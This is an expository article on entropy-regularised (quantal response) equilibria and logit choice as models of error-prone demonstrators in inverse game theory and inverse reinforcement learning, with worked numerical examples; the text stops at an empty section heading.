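# Entropy-regularised equilibria as models of imperfectly rational demonstrators

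## Demonstrators, equilibria and the assumption of exact optimality

An entropy-regularised equilibrium models how several decision-makers act when each one's result depends on what the others do and none of them chooses perfectly. Every player takes better actions more often than worse ones, and no action has probability zero. The best-known version, the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, who wanted a theory that fits what people do in laboratory games. Researchers have since used the same model in reverse, to infer what agents want from how they act. The observed agent is called the *demonstrator*. The term in many papers is "expert", although the interesting cases are those where the demonstrator makes mistakes.

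Inferring a demonstrator's goals from its actions requires an assumption about how well it acts. A chess player who gives away a queen may have wanted to lose or may have blundered, and we can't tell which from the move alone. The traditional assumption is that the demonstrator acts exactly optimally, which rules out a blunder. In game theory, this means assuming that the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

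### Games, payoffs and best responses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes with respect to the agents' preferences, including outcomes none of them intended. The standard formal description goes back to *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). Each of n players has a finite set of pure strategies, which in a single-move game are the available actions. Each combination of actions, one per player, gives every player a payoff, a number that measures how much that player values the result. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its payoff is an expected value, the average payoff over all combinations of actions, weighted by their probabilities.

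A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, as in two-player poker. In a general-sum game they need not, so the players may have partly or wholly common interests. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had built a theory of two-player zero-sum games and treated larger games through the coalitions that players might form. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, left out coalitions and assumed that each player acts independently, without communicating with the others. Under this assumption, an observer can calculate the probability of a joint action by multiplying the players' separate probabilities.

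A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile of strategies, one per player, in which everybody plays a best response to everybody else. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy pᵢ,

uᵢ(pᵢ\*, p₋ᵢ\*) ≥ uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ\*),

where uᵢ is the expected payoff of player i and p₋ᵢ\* stands for the equilibrium strategies of the other players. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one such profile, provided that players may mix.

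The running example is a small coordination game in which two players each choose Stag or Hare without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) uses the same game with the same numbers. The labels come from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. In the usual version, a lone hunter can still catch a hare. Here, both players get zero if their choices differ, which simplifies the arithmetic.

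Suppose the other player chooses Stag with probability q. Stag then earns 3q on average and Hare earns 1 − q, a difference of 4q − 1. Stag is the best response if q is above 1/4, and Hare is if q is below 1/4. At exactly 1/4 the two actions earn the same. The game therefore has three Nash equilibria: both play Stag, both play Hare, or each plays Stag with probability 1/4. In the mixed equilibrium each player expects 3/4, less than in either of the others, because the players choose different actions with probability 3/8.

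### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

Game theorists usually derive behaviour from payoffs, but inverse game theory starts with observed behaviour and looks for payoffs that could explain it. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) frames the problem as finding which reward functions would rationalise what the players did. It traces the problem through economics and optimisation, under names such as model estimation, inverse optimisation and computational rationalisation. In machine learning, the problem is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). There, a reward function gives a payoff for each action in each state of the world, and the demonstrator acts over many steps.

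Much of the econometric work concerns auctions, where an auctioneer sees bids and wants to know the valuations behind them. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes online auctions as a recent focus of that literature. Another application is security. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) gives the example of a defender who wants to know an adversary's payoffs as well as its observed strategy, because the strategy is a response to the present defences. If the rangers in a wildlife park change their patrols, last year's record of where poachers went is a poor guide to where they will go next, but an estimate of what the poachers gain in each place still applies.

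Several payoff functions can usually explain the same behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed play. Whether estimating a set or making a single best guess, the observer needs an equilibrium concept to link payoffs to behaviour. For each candidate payoff function, the observer computes the equilibrium, which gives the probability of each action, and uses it to calculate how probable the recorded actions would be. This probability is called the *likelihood* of the candidate.

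### What exact optimality requires

Under exact optimality, a demonstrator takes an action with positive probability only if no other action has a higher expected payoff. An action that falls short by a thousandth of a unit is therefore excluded, just as a catastrophic one is. In an equilibrium, players' beliefs must also be correct, since each player responds to what the others actually do. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) describes the principles behind the Nash equilibrium as jointly eliminating errors in decisions and beliefs.

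An equilibrium concept can be read as a claim about how rational agents ought to play or as a prediction of how agents will play, as *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) points out. Inference from behaviour depends entirely on the predictive reading, which is the weaker of the two. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) cite experiments in which Nash equilibrium failed to describe how people played, including one whose subjects were professional game theorists. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) raises the same doubt about games in which one side moves first, as when a platform sets a price before its users react. It notes that existing methods assume optimal reactions, which one can hardly expect.

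The assumption that demonstrators are exactly optimal does a good deal of harm, because statistical inference breaks down as soon as the assumption fails, and in some games even when it holds.

### One mistake gives the truth a likelihood of zero

Suppose two people play the running example for fifty rounds and between them choose Stag 99 times and Hare once. The observer computes the likelihood of this record under the true payoffs, assuming that the pair kept to one equilibrium throughout. The likelihood is zero if that equilibrium was both Stag, because Hare was played once, and zero if it was both Hare, because Stag was played. Under the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses Stag with probability 1/4, it is (1/4)⁹⁹ × 3/4, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰. Assuming instead that the players tossed fair coins gives a far higher likelihood, about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

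Assuming exact equilibrium distorts the observer's estimate of the payoffs as well as the score. Suppose the payoff is a when both players choose Stag and d when both choose Hare, where a and d are unknown and positive, and mismatches still pay 0. The mixed equilibrium then puts probability d/(a + d) on Stag. An observer who assumes exact equilibrium and looks for the most likely payoffs will match that probability to the observed 0.99 and conclude that d is 99 times a, even though the pair nearly always coordinated on Stag. A single slip causes this error, since every positive a and d would have fitted perfectly if the pair had played Stag all hundred times.

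Here the mixed equilibrium at least kept the likelihood above zero. It cannot do so if the mistaken action is *strictly dominated*, meaning that some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, because no Nash equilibrium assigns such an action positive probability. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* identifies this as the case in which the problem is most serious. A single decision that contradicts a deterministic model makes the likelihood zero for all values of the parameters being estimated, so the data can no longer favour one value over another.

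Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled 13,863 observed choices in 142 two-player games from ten published studies. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to some action that at least one subject took. Bland and Turocy (2024) call this the zero-likelihood problem in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*.

A Nash equilibrium can give probability zero to actions that people take. To test it fairly, Wright and Leyton-Brown used a simple fix: with some probability, fitted to data, each player abandons the equilibrium strategy and picks an action uniformly at random. Every action then has positive probability, but a player who errs is as likely to choose a ruinous action as a nearly optimal one, and the equilibrium strategies do not account for other players' errors. Wright and Leyton-Brown also considered and rejected the ε-equilibrium, in which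 each player need only come within ε of the best attainable payoff. It can still give probability zero to actions that people take, and for any positive ε every game has infinitely many such equilibria.

### Ties leave the prediction open

Exact optimality can fail to yield a prediction even for a demonstrator who never errs. Against a partner who plays Stag with probability 1/4, always playing Stag, always playing Hare and every mixture of the two all earn 3/4. All of these strategies are therefore best responses, and an observer who knew the demonstrator's payoffs and the partner's strategy exactly could still not say how often to expect Stag.

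The mixed equilibrium sets the frequency of Stag at 1/4 because that frequency keeps the *other* player indifferent. If the row player's payoff when both choose Stag rose from 3 to 5, the row player would still choose Stag a quarter of the time in the mixed equilibrium, while the column player's frequency would drop to 1/6. In some experiments, however, people change their behaviour when their own payoffs change. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* lists this among the effects that the Nash equilibrium fails to capture.

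The prediction jumps near a tie. With the partner still at 1/4, the best response is Stag with certainty if both playing Stag pays 3.01, but Hare with certainty if it pays 2.99. Ling and colleagues give this discontinuity as one reason for abandoning the Nash equilibrium. They wanted to learn payoffs by gradient methods, which improve an estimate in small steps and need predictions that change smoothly with the payoffs.

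### Several equilibria, and no rule for choosing

The payoffs in the running example are compatible with two players who always choose Stag and with two who always choose Hare. In the second pair, each player chooses Hare because the other does, though both would be better off if both chose Stag. An observer who assumes they choose Hare because they prefer that outcome will therefore be wrong.

To compute the likelihood of a payoff function with several equilibria, the observer needs the probability of each equilibrium, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not give. Wright and Leyton-Brown could only bound how well the Nash prediction performed. They reported its performance with the equilibrium that best fitted the test data, with the one that fitted worst, and on average over all of them. They admitted that using the test data to pick equilibria was a form of cheating and could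 not be done in real prediction.

The problem is milder with a single agent. There may be several optimal policies, but they all achieve the same value. Nash equilibria, however, generally differ in value, which Freihaut and Ramponi treat as a basic difference between single-agent and multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Two-player zero-sum games lie in between, since the equilibrium strategies may not be unique but all equilibria yield the same expected payoffs.

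The observer has even more candidates to choose from if the equilibrium concept is loosened in other ways. In a *correlated equilibrium*, the players' random choices may depend on one another, for instance through a shared signal such as a traffic light, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. To choose among them, Waugh and co-authors selected the correlated equilibrium with the greatest entropy, a measure of randomness.

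### Trajectories in large populations

These difficulties compound when behaviour runs over many steps. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, set them out for *mean field games*, the limit of a game with very many similar players. Each player responds to the mean field, the distribution of the whole population over the possible states, rather than to other players individually. In an epidemic, for example, the mean field could be the shares of healthy and infected people. A mean-field Nash equilibrium consists of a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state at each time, and a sequence of mean fields. The policy must maximise a player's expected total reward given the mean fields, and the mean fields must be those that arise when everybody follows the policy. Chen and colleagues call this a "hard" equilibrium,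 a convenient term for any equilibrium in which all players best-respond exactly.

The observer's data are trajectories, which are records of the states a demonstrator passed through and the actions it took. Chen and colleagues wanted to apply maximum entropy IRL, an established method for a single agent. It gives a trajectory with total reward R a probability proportional to exp(R) multiplied by the probability of the chance events along the way, and searches for the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The method therefore needs a rule that gives every trajectory a probability under each candidate reward function. They argue that a hard equilibrium supplies no usable rule of this kind, because it forbids the suboptimal actions that maximum entropy IRL allows with low probability.

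An equilibrium policy, together with the laws of chance, generates a distribution over trajectories, but the reward function alone does not determine the policy, because there can be ties and multiple equilibria. Under any such policy, a trajectory with even one suboptimal step has probability zero. This problem grows with the length of the record. A demonstrator who chooses optimally 98% of the time, independently at each step, has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing fifty steps without a lapse, so nearly two thirds of its trajectories would be impossible under its own true rewards. Chen and colleagues give an ordinary example of a lapse, in which a restaurant customer in a hurry orders an acceptable dish instead of a favourite one.

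### The soft alternative and its notation

In a *soft equilibrium*, each player maximises its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its own strategy, −Σ p(a) log p(a), given the other players' strategies. Every action then has a positive probability, which in a one-shot game is proportional to exp(expected payoff / τ), so any finite record of play is possible. Each player also has exactly one best response to the others' strategies, but a game may still have more than one soft equilibrium.

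The weight τ is the *temperature*. At τ = 0, the entropy term vanishes and behaviour is exactly optimal. As τ increases to infinity, choice becomes uniformly random. The inverse, λ = 1/τ, is the *rationality parameter*, which many economists call precision. It is 0 for uniformly random choice and tends to infinity as behaviour approaches exact optimality.

Neither number can be interpreted without the unit of payoff. As Bland and Turocy note, λ is measured in units of inverse utility. A λ that suits payoffs in cents must be multiplied by 100 to describe the same behaviour with payoffs in dollars. The worked example in Wright and Leyton-Brown mistakenly divides by 100. Since only the ratio of payoffs to τ affects behaviour, some authors set the temperature τ to 1 and let the scale of the payoffs determine how random the behaviour is.

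Notation varies between papers and can mislead readers. Freihaut and Ramponi write λ for the weight on entropy, so a larger λ means noisier play, the reverse of its meaning in the QRE literature. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, uses another letter for the same weight.

| Source | Weight on entropy (τ) | Inverse weight (λ) | Watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland and Turocy | | λ | |
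| Wright and Leyton-Brown | | λ | τ is the mean number of reasoning steps in a rival model |
| Ling and colleagues | 1 | 1 | λ appears only in a note |
| Chen and colleagues | β, usually 1 | | τ is a trajectory |
| Freihaut and Ramponi | λ | | a separate λ for each player |
| *Reinforcement Learning* | α | | |

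## How a single decision-maker errs under entropy regularisation

Once the other players' strategies are fixed, each action has a definite expected payoff, so a player in a soft equilibrium faces the same problem as someone who chooses alone. We write u(a) for the expected payoff of action a and p(a) for the probability of choosing it.

### Entropy and the logit response

The Shannon entropy of a probability distribution p over a finite set of actions is

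H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

with natural logarithms and 0 log 0 counted as zero. It measures how hard the choice is to predict. A certain choice has entropy 0 and a fair coin toss has entropy log 2, about 0.69. With N actions the highest possible value is log N, which belongs to the uniform distribution.

The player maximises Σ p(a)u(a) + τH(p) over the probability simplex, the set of all p whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. With a multiplier μ for the sum, the Lagrangian is

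L = Σ p(a)u(a) − τ Σ p(a) log p(a) + μ(1 − Σ p(a)).

Setting its derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

u(a) − τ log p(a) − τ − μ = 0, and so p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) · exp(−1 − μ/τ).

The second factor is the same for every action, and it must take the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the logit response, which machine-learning researchers call softmax:

p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ), where the sum runs over all actions b.

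The Lagrangian left out the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. The solution satisfies it anyway, because the slope of −p log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so moving a little probability onto an unused action always raises the objective.

Exactly one distribution p maximises the entropy-regularised payoff. The average payoff is linear in p, and the entropy is strictly concave, with second derivatives of −1/p(a). If two different distributions both reached the maximum, their midpoint would have the mean of their average payoffs and more than the mean of their entropies, so its regularised payoff would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

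Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives u(a) − τ log p(a) = τ log Σ exp(u(b)/τ) for every action a. The objective is the average of the left side over actions, weighted by p, so its optimal value is τ log Σ exp(u(b)/τ).

With three actions that pay 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these results:

| τ | p(pays 2) | p(pays 1) | p(pays 0) | Average payoff | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
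| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.575 | 2.408 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.981 | 2.005 |

Only differences in payoff matter, since the ratio of the probabilities of choosing actions a and b is exp((u(a) − u(b))/τ). If a's payoff is one unit higher than b's, a is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at τ = 1 and about 55 times as likely at τ = 0.25.

The logit rule also specifies how to choose between tied actions, which exact optimality leaves open. Against a partner who plays Stag with probability 1/4, both actions are equally good, and the logit response chooses each with probability 1/2 at any temperature. If the payoff for both choosing Stag rises from 2.99 to 3.01, the probability of Stag at τ = 0.25 rises from 0.4975 to 0.5025, while under the exact best response it jumps from 0 to 1. As τ tends to zero, the logit response approaches a uniform choice among the best actions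 (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*).

### Cheap errors and expensive ones

The simplest alternative is the uniform tremble that Wright and Leyton-Brown added to the Nash equilibrium, in which a player who errs picks an action at random. Suppose the player trembles often enough that the best of the three actions has probability 0.665, as it does under the logit rule at τ = 1. The other two then have probability 0.167 each. If the worst action pays −10 instead of 0, its logit probability drops from 0.090 to about 4.5 in a million. Its tremble probability stays at 0.167, so the trembling player's average payoff falls below zero.

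An observer learns very little from trembles, because they show which action is best but make the others equally frequent whatever their payoffs. Under the logit rule, the observer can compute from the logarithm of the ratio of the two lower frequencies, 0.245 and 0.090, that the middle action is worth τ more than the worst.

Some real errors do resemble trembles, though. A player whose finger slips on the keyboard is about as likely to hit a ruinous key as a harmless one. If such a player takes the action with payoff −10 once in a hundred rounds, the logit rule matches that frequency only when τ is about 3. The middle action then has a probability of about 0.41, so an observer who fits τ to this rare slip would expect the player to choose very poorly between the two good actions.

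### Four readings of one formula

Researchers have reached the logit formula from several directions, and they attach different meanings to it.

Economists often derive it from random shocks. The decision-maker perceives the payoff of each action as u(a) + ξ(a), where ξ(a) is a random error, and picks the action that looks best at that moment. Suppose the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel or extreme value distribution with scale τ, under which an error is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/τ)). Write Z for Σ exp(u(b)/τ). The probability density for action a to look best with a perceived payoff of x is then

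(1/τ) · exp((u(a) − x)/τ) · exp(−Z e^(−x/τ)),

and integrating over x gives exp(u(a)/τ)/Z, the logit formula again. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, trace the result to unpublished work by Holman and Marley. They credit McFadden (1974) and Yellott (1977) with the proof that the noise must have this distribution. They also remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why it should.

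A different tradition assumes that precise choice takes effort. Since the entropy of a uniform choice is log N, the entropy term τH(p) equals τ log N minus a penalty of τ times the relative entropy Σ p(a) log(p(a)/(1/N)). The player therefore acts as if uniform random choice took no effort and every departure from it took some. *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2002) derives the logit rule from a decision-maker who must make an effort to implement any outcome, and gives axioms for the measure of effort that produces this rule.

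Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, consider cases such as an antelope that must choose which way to flee before it can compare all the paths. They assume that the resources needed to narrow down a set of possibilities depend only on the probabilities involved, are greater for less probable events, and add up over successive steps. Only a multiple of −log(probability) has these properties. Their decision-maker starts from a habitual distribution p₀, which it follows if it has no resources for deliberation, and ends with probabilities proportional to p₀(a) exp(u(a)/τ). This reduces to the logit rule if p₀ is uniform.

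In Matějka and McKay's own model the cost falls on information. The decision-maker doesn't know the payoffs, has prior beliefs about them, and can investigate before choosing. The price of an investigation is τ times the expected reduction in entropy, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions needed. The best strategy gives action a the probability

P⁰(a) exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ P⁰(b) exp(u(b)/τ),

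where P⁰(a) is the overall probability of choosing a, averaged over everything the payoffs might be. If the actions look alike in advance, all the P⁰(a) are equal and the ordinary logit rule follows. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, also model the cost of avoiding mistakes as a reduction in entropy, and they set beside this a neural model in which the utilities themselves are random and depend on context.

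Entropy can also describe the observer's ignorance. The physicist Edwin Jaynes used information theory in 1957 to reinterpret statistical mechanics, and a modeller who follows the principle of maximum entropy chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that fit the known facts. Brian Ziebart and his colleagues brought the principle into inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. Suppose an observer knows only that the three payoffs are 2, 1 and 0 and that the demonstrator earns 1.575 on average. Maximising entropy under that constraint gives probabilities proportional to exp(θu(a)), where θ is the Lagrange multiplier for the average payoff. Here θ = 1, which gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. The rationality parameter λ is then a multiplier in the observer's calculation and need not correspond to anything in the demonstrator. *A Primer on Maximum Causal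 Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a further justification: the maximum entropy distribution minimises the observer's expected logarithmic loss if an adversary may pick the true distribution from those that fit the facts.

Finally, many researchers add entropy because it makes computation easier. Chen and colleagues use it to model bounded rationality, and contrast this with earlier work on mean field games that used it to stabilise algorithms and help them converge. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, an entropy term also keeps the program exploring. Researchers who add entropy for computational reasons choose τ for convenience and need not believe that any demonstrator errs.

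### Which readings describe a mind

The shock and cost readings justify entropy regularisation by a claim about the decision-maker, either that perceived payoffs fluctuate or that the decision-maker trades accuracy against effort, whereas least commitment and computational convenience require no such claim. Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often combine the two kinds of justification. Gleave and Toyer, for instance, present entropy both as a tie-breaking principle for the modeller and as a bonus that allows suboptimal actions to be modelled as random mistakes. If predictions fail, the claim about mistakes is refuted, but the tie-breaking principle is not, since the modeller may have left out a relevant fact.

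Higher stakes can distinguish the psychological accounts. If all payoffs are ten times larger and the shocks stay the same size, the probability of choosing the best of the three actions rises from 0.665 at τ = 1 to above 0.9999. A decision-maker who loses a constant amount of utility per unit of information improves by the same amount, because more attention is now worthwhile. Matějka and McKay also discuss a decision-maker with a fixed capacity for information, who cannot attend more closely when the stakes rise. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves that person's best strategy, and so the error rate, unchanged. An observer who estimated τ from decisions about small sums would need to know which account was right before applying the estimate to large ones.

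Prior beliefs matter only if information is costly. In Matějka and McKay's model, a decision-maker may choose an action with exactly zero probability, even if that action has some chance of being the best. The model therefore loses the property that made the soft model attractive for inference, which is that every action has positive probability.

Adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen under rational inattention, but never under random shocks. In an example from Matějka and McKay, one option always pays 1/2, and a second pays 1 in an unlikely state of the world and 0 otherwise. A person who is confident enough that the unlikely state hasn't occurred takes the first option without investigating. Investigating becomes worthwhile when there is a third option that pays a large sum in the likely state and loses the same sum in the unlikely one. A person who then finds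 that the unlikely state has occurred has reason to take the second option, which they would never have chosen before.

Tests of this kind need variation in the menu or in beliefs, because one person's choices from a single menu under unchanging beliefs cannot distinguish costly information from random shocks. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, prove that for any one prior, costly information can reproduce the choice probabilities of every model with additive random shocks, provided that the cost function may differ from Shannon's.

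The readings also imply different levels of welfare for the decision-maker. The optimal value at τ = 1 is 2.408, which exceeds the best action's payoff because the objective rewards randomness. If the entropy term represents a penalty on precision, the constant τ log 3 must be subtracted, which gives 1.309. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000), an earlier version of their article, identifies this adjustment for the number of alternatives as a difference from the random-shock approach.

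### Choices over many steps

Most inverse reinforcement learning models a single demonstrator who acts over time with a Markov decision process. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′ with known probabilities. The agent's policy π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The agent may discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. The soft agent maximises the expected discounted sum, over the states it visits, of its reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy in that state.

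At the last step this is the one-shot problem, with an optimal value of τ log Σ exp(r(s, a)/τ). One step earlier, the agent adds the discounted value of the state it expects to reach to the immediate reward, and the same problem arises again. Repeating this backwards gives the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

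Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the entropy-regularised policy afterwards, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. In the Bellman optimality equations, the second line is instead V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a). If the process never ends, the equations still have a unique solution for any γ below 1.

An entropy-regularised agent favours states that leave more choices open, because the entropy of its later choices counts towards its objective. For example, an agent might start with a choice between stopping for a reward of 1 and going on to a second state with two exits, each of which also gives a reward of 1. An exactly optimal agent is indifferent between stopping and going on. With τ = 1 and no discounting, the second state has the value log(e + e), or about 1.69, so the entropy-regularised agent goes on with probability 2/3.

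The agent in the example can follow three trajectories, each with a total reward of 1, and takes each with probability 1/3. This is a case of a general law. If transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting, multiplying the policy's probabilities along a trajectory cancels all the intermediate values V, and what remains is

P(trajectory) = exp(R/τ) / exp(V(s₀)/τ),

where R is the total reward and s₀ the starting state. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and the probability falls exponentially with the reward forgone.

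Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning leads to the same equations, starting from the observer's problem. As Gleave and Toyer present it, the observer describes behaviour by features, such as a driver's minutes on motorways and number of turns. The observer then picks the policy with the most entropy among those that match the demonstrator's expected total of each feature. Each feature's constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, and solving the problem gives the soft Bellman equations at temperature 1, with a reward equal to the sum of the features weighted by their multipliers. If minutes on motorways have a negative multiplier, then in the model, the driver dislikes motorways.

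The multipliers also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under the soft policy. Maximising likelihood still makes sense if the observer replaces the weighted sum with a neural network or another non-linear reward, but Gleave and Toyer note that the original maximum-entropy justification no longer applies. The model must then be justified by the assumption that demonstrators err in this way, or by its success in practice.

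### Chance in the environment and causal entropy

The trajectory law is exact only if transitions are deterministic. Multiplying exp(R/τ) by the probability of the chance events, the weighting that Chen and colleagues start from, does not correctly extend the law to random environments. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100.

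Without discounting and with τ = 1, the safe trajectory has weight e, about 2.72. The lucky shortcut has weight e/2, about 1.36, and the unlucky one has practically none. After normalisation, the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never fails. No real policy can achieve this, since anyone who takes the shortcut fails half the time. With a discount factor below about 0.31, which reduces the value of the slower route, the extended law makes the shortcut the more probable choice. The soft Bellman equations, by contrast, use expected values. The shortcut is then worth −49.5 and the safe path 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about 10⁻²².

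The Shannon entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of the randomness in the agent's choices and the randomness in the transitions. An agent that maximised this sum would seek out actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted contribution from the transitions "bonus entropy" and notes that it attracts the learned policy to highly random states.

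Ziebart's later work therefore uses *causal entropy*, which adds up only the entropy of the agent's choices, each conditional on what the agent could know when it chose. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains that this entropy is called "causal" because it excludes future information. Ordinary conditional entropy instead measures how uncertain an action is to someone who has seen the entire sequence of states, including whether the shortcut succeeded. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the causal method coincides with the 2008 one if transitions are deterministic.

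### Listing an option twice

The agent that went on with probability 2/3 did so because the second state had two exits, though both gave the same reward. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this kind of behaviour in a 1960 review of Duncan Luce's book on choice. Luce had derived the logit rule from an axiom called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

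In the best-known version of the objection, a traveller is indifferent between a bus and a train and takes each half the time. A second bus then appears, identical to the first except for its colour. The logit rule keeps the ratio of train to first bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so each option gets a probability of 1/3. One would expect the train to keep its 1/2 and the buses to share the rest.

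Listing an option k times has the same effect on its total probability as raising its payoff by τ log k. The distortion is large when behaviour is noisy. Of the three actions that pay 2, 1 and 0, the worst has a probability of 0.090 at τ = 1. If the menu lists it ten times, the copies have a combined probability of 0.497, and the best action has only 0.367. At τ = 0.25, the ten copies have a combined probability of 0.003.

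An observer who infers payoffs must therefore decide what counts as one action. Suppose the traveller sees the choice as bus or train and still takes each half the time, but the observer lists two buses as separate actions. Each bus then appears in a quarter of the records and the train in half. The observer will conclude that each bus is worth τ log 2 less than the train, although the traveller is indifferent.

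Defenders of random shocks can reply that the mistake is to assume the shocks are independent. If a traveller's momentary feelings are about buses in general, both buses receive the same shock, so the second bus doesn't raise the chance that some bus looks best, and the train keeps its probability of one half. Partial correlation gives results in between. In the nested logit model, which groups similar options, the pair of buses gains ρτ log 2 instead of τ log 2, where ρ runs from 0 for identical shocks to 1 for independent ones. At ρ = 1/2, the buses together have a probability of about 0.59. The cost-of-effort approach can accommodate this too, since Mattsson and Weibull's earlier version covers the generalised extreme value models, which include nested logit.

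Models of costly information also give a similar answer. Matějka and McKay prove that a decision-maker who knows in advance that two actions always pay the same treats them as one, so their combined probability equals the probability the original action had alone. If the two payoffs are merely correlated, the combined probability falls as they become more alike. Ortega and Braun's formula gives the intuitive result if the train has a habitual probability of 1/2 and each bus 1/4.

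All these repairs require knowing which options resemble each other, and the observer may not know this. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* gives the example of a retailer who chooses a price each period and sees the profit only at that price, so the retailer can learn how uncertain profits are at each price but not how the errors at different prices move together. The paper proposes fixing the distribution of each error separately, then assuming the dependence between them that maximises the expected payoff of the best-looking action. Depending on the separate distributions, this yields the logit rule or others, including sparsemax, which can give poor actions a probability of exactly zero. In the paper's simulations, the approach reproduces effects of duplicated options that the standard logit model misses.

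## Equilibrium among players who allow for each other's errors

The logit response describes one player facing fixed strategies. In a game, the other players also make errors, and a player who expects those errors may want to act differently. Economists developed the quantal response equilibrium for this situation. A small game shows why simply adding noise to the Nash equilibrium is not enough.

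### Why adding noise to Nash play is not enough

In a matching-pennies game, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Below, Row wants a match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and one match is worth nine times as much as the other. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

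Let x be the probability that Row plays Top and y the probability that Column plays Left. Row earns 9y from Top and 1 − y from Bottom, so Top is better by 10y − 1. Column earns 1 − x from Left and x from Right, so Right is better by 2x − 1. Both players are indifferent in the only Nash equilibrium, so x = 0.5 and y = 0.1.

Now suppose that each player abandons its equilibrium strategy 20% of the time and picks an action at random. Row still plays Top half the time, but Column's frequency of Left rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Top then earns Row 1.62 on average, and Bottom earns 0.82. Row should therefore choose Top whenever it chooses deliberately, but in this model it still chooses Bottom half the time.

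The case for a new equilibrium concept rests on four premises:

1. Each player sometimes takes a worse action.
2. A player's best action depends on how often the others take each of theirs, errors included.
3. Players know how often the others err, and in which direction.
4. Players respond to this knowledge, though imperfectly.

If all four hold, Row moves towards Top. Column then moves towards Right, which makes Top less attractive again, so each player's errors affect the other's. Play can settle only at frequencies where each player's noisy response to the others' actual behaviour matches what the others already expect. Nash frequencies with added noise generally do not meet this condition.

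In some games, assuming that the other player makes no errors changes the predictions little. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting beats cooperating by 5 if the other player cooperates and by 4 if the other defects. At τ = 2.5, a logit player who is certain that the other will defect cooperates with probability 0.168. In the equilibrium where both players allow for each other's errors, that probability is 0.159.

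The third premise is the most contentious. In the book *Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey defend a modest version of it, that people realise they cannot perfectly predict what others will do, but the equilibrium requires considerably more.

### Definition and existence

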